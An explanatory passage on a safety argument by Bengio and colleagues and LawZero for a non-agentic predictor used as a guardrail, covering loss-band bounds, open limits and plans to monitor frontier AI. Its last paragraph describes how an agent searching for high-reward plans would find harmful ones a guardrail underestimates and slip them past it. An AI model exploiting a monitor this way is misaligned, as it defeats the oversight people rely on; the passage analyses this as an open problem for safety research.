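If all possible predictors are sorted into bands by their training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Like the quantilizer's bound, this one multiplies a base probability by the largest factor by which selection can raise it. If R were 10^-9 and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

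A developer sets a quantilizer's factor by choosing q, but nobody has measured C or R for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, which a random predictor is very unlikely to make, and that C is small because no training signal favors such a pattern. The theorem gives a bound if both claims hold, but it doesn't establish either one. A goal-directed process might still arise inside the network by accident, and Bengio and colleagues concede that inspection could miss beliefs the system can't put into words.

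The argument also does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built around the predictor. It sets out what the component that rewrites sources must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero expects to use the system to monitor frontier AI systems and block harmful actions. According to LawZero (2026), NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026 for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

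Guardrails have the same problem as world models. A capable agent that searches for high-reward plans the guardrail accepts will tend to find plans whose danger the guardrail underestimates. If a guardrail misses one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 1,000 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The 2024 paper lists this kind of loophole as an open problem, and the 2026 argument leaves adversarial queries to future work.
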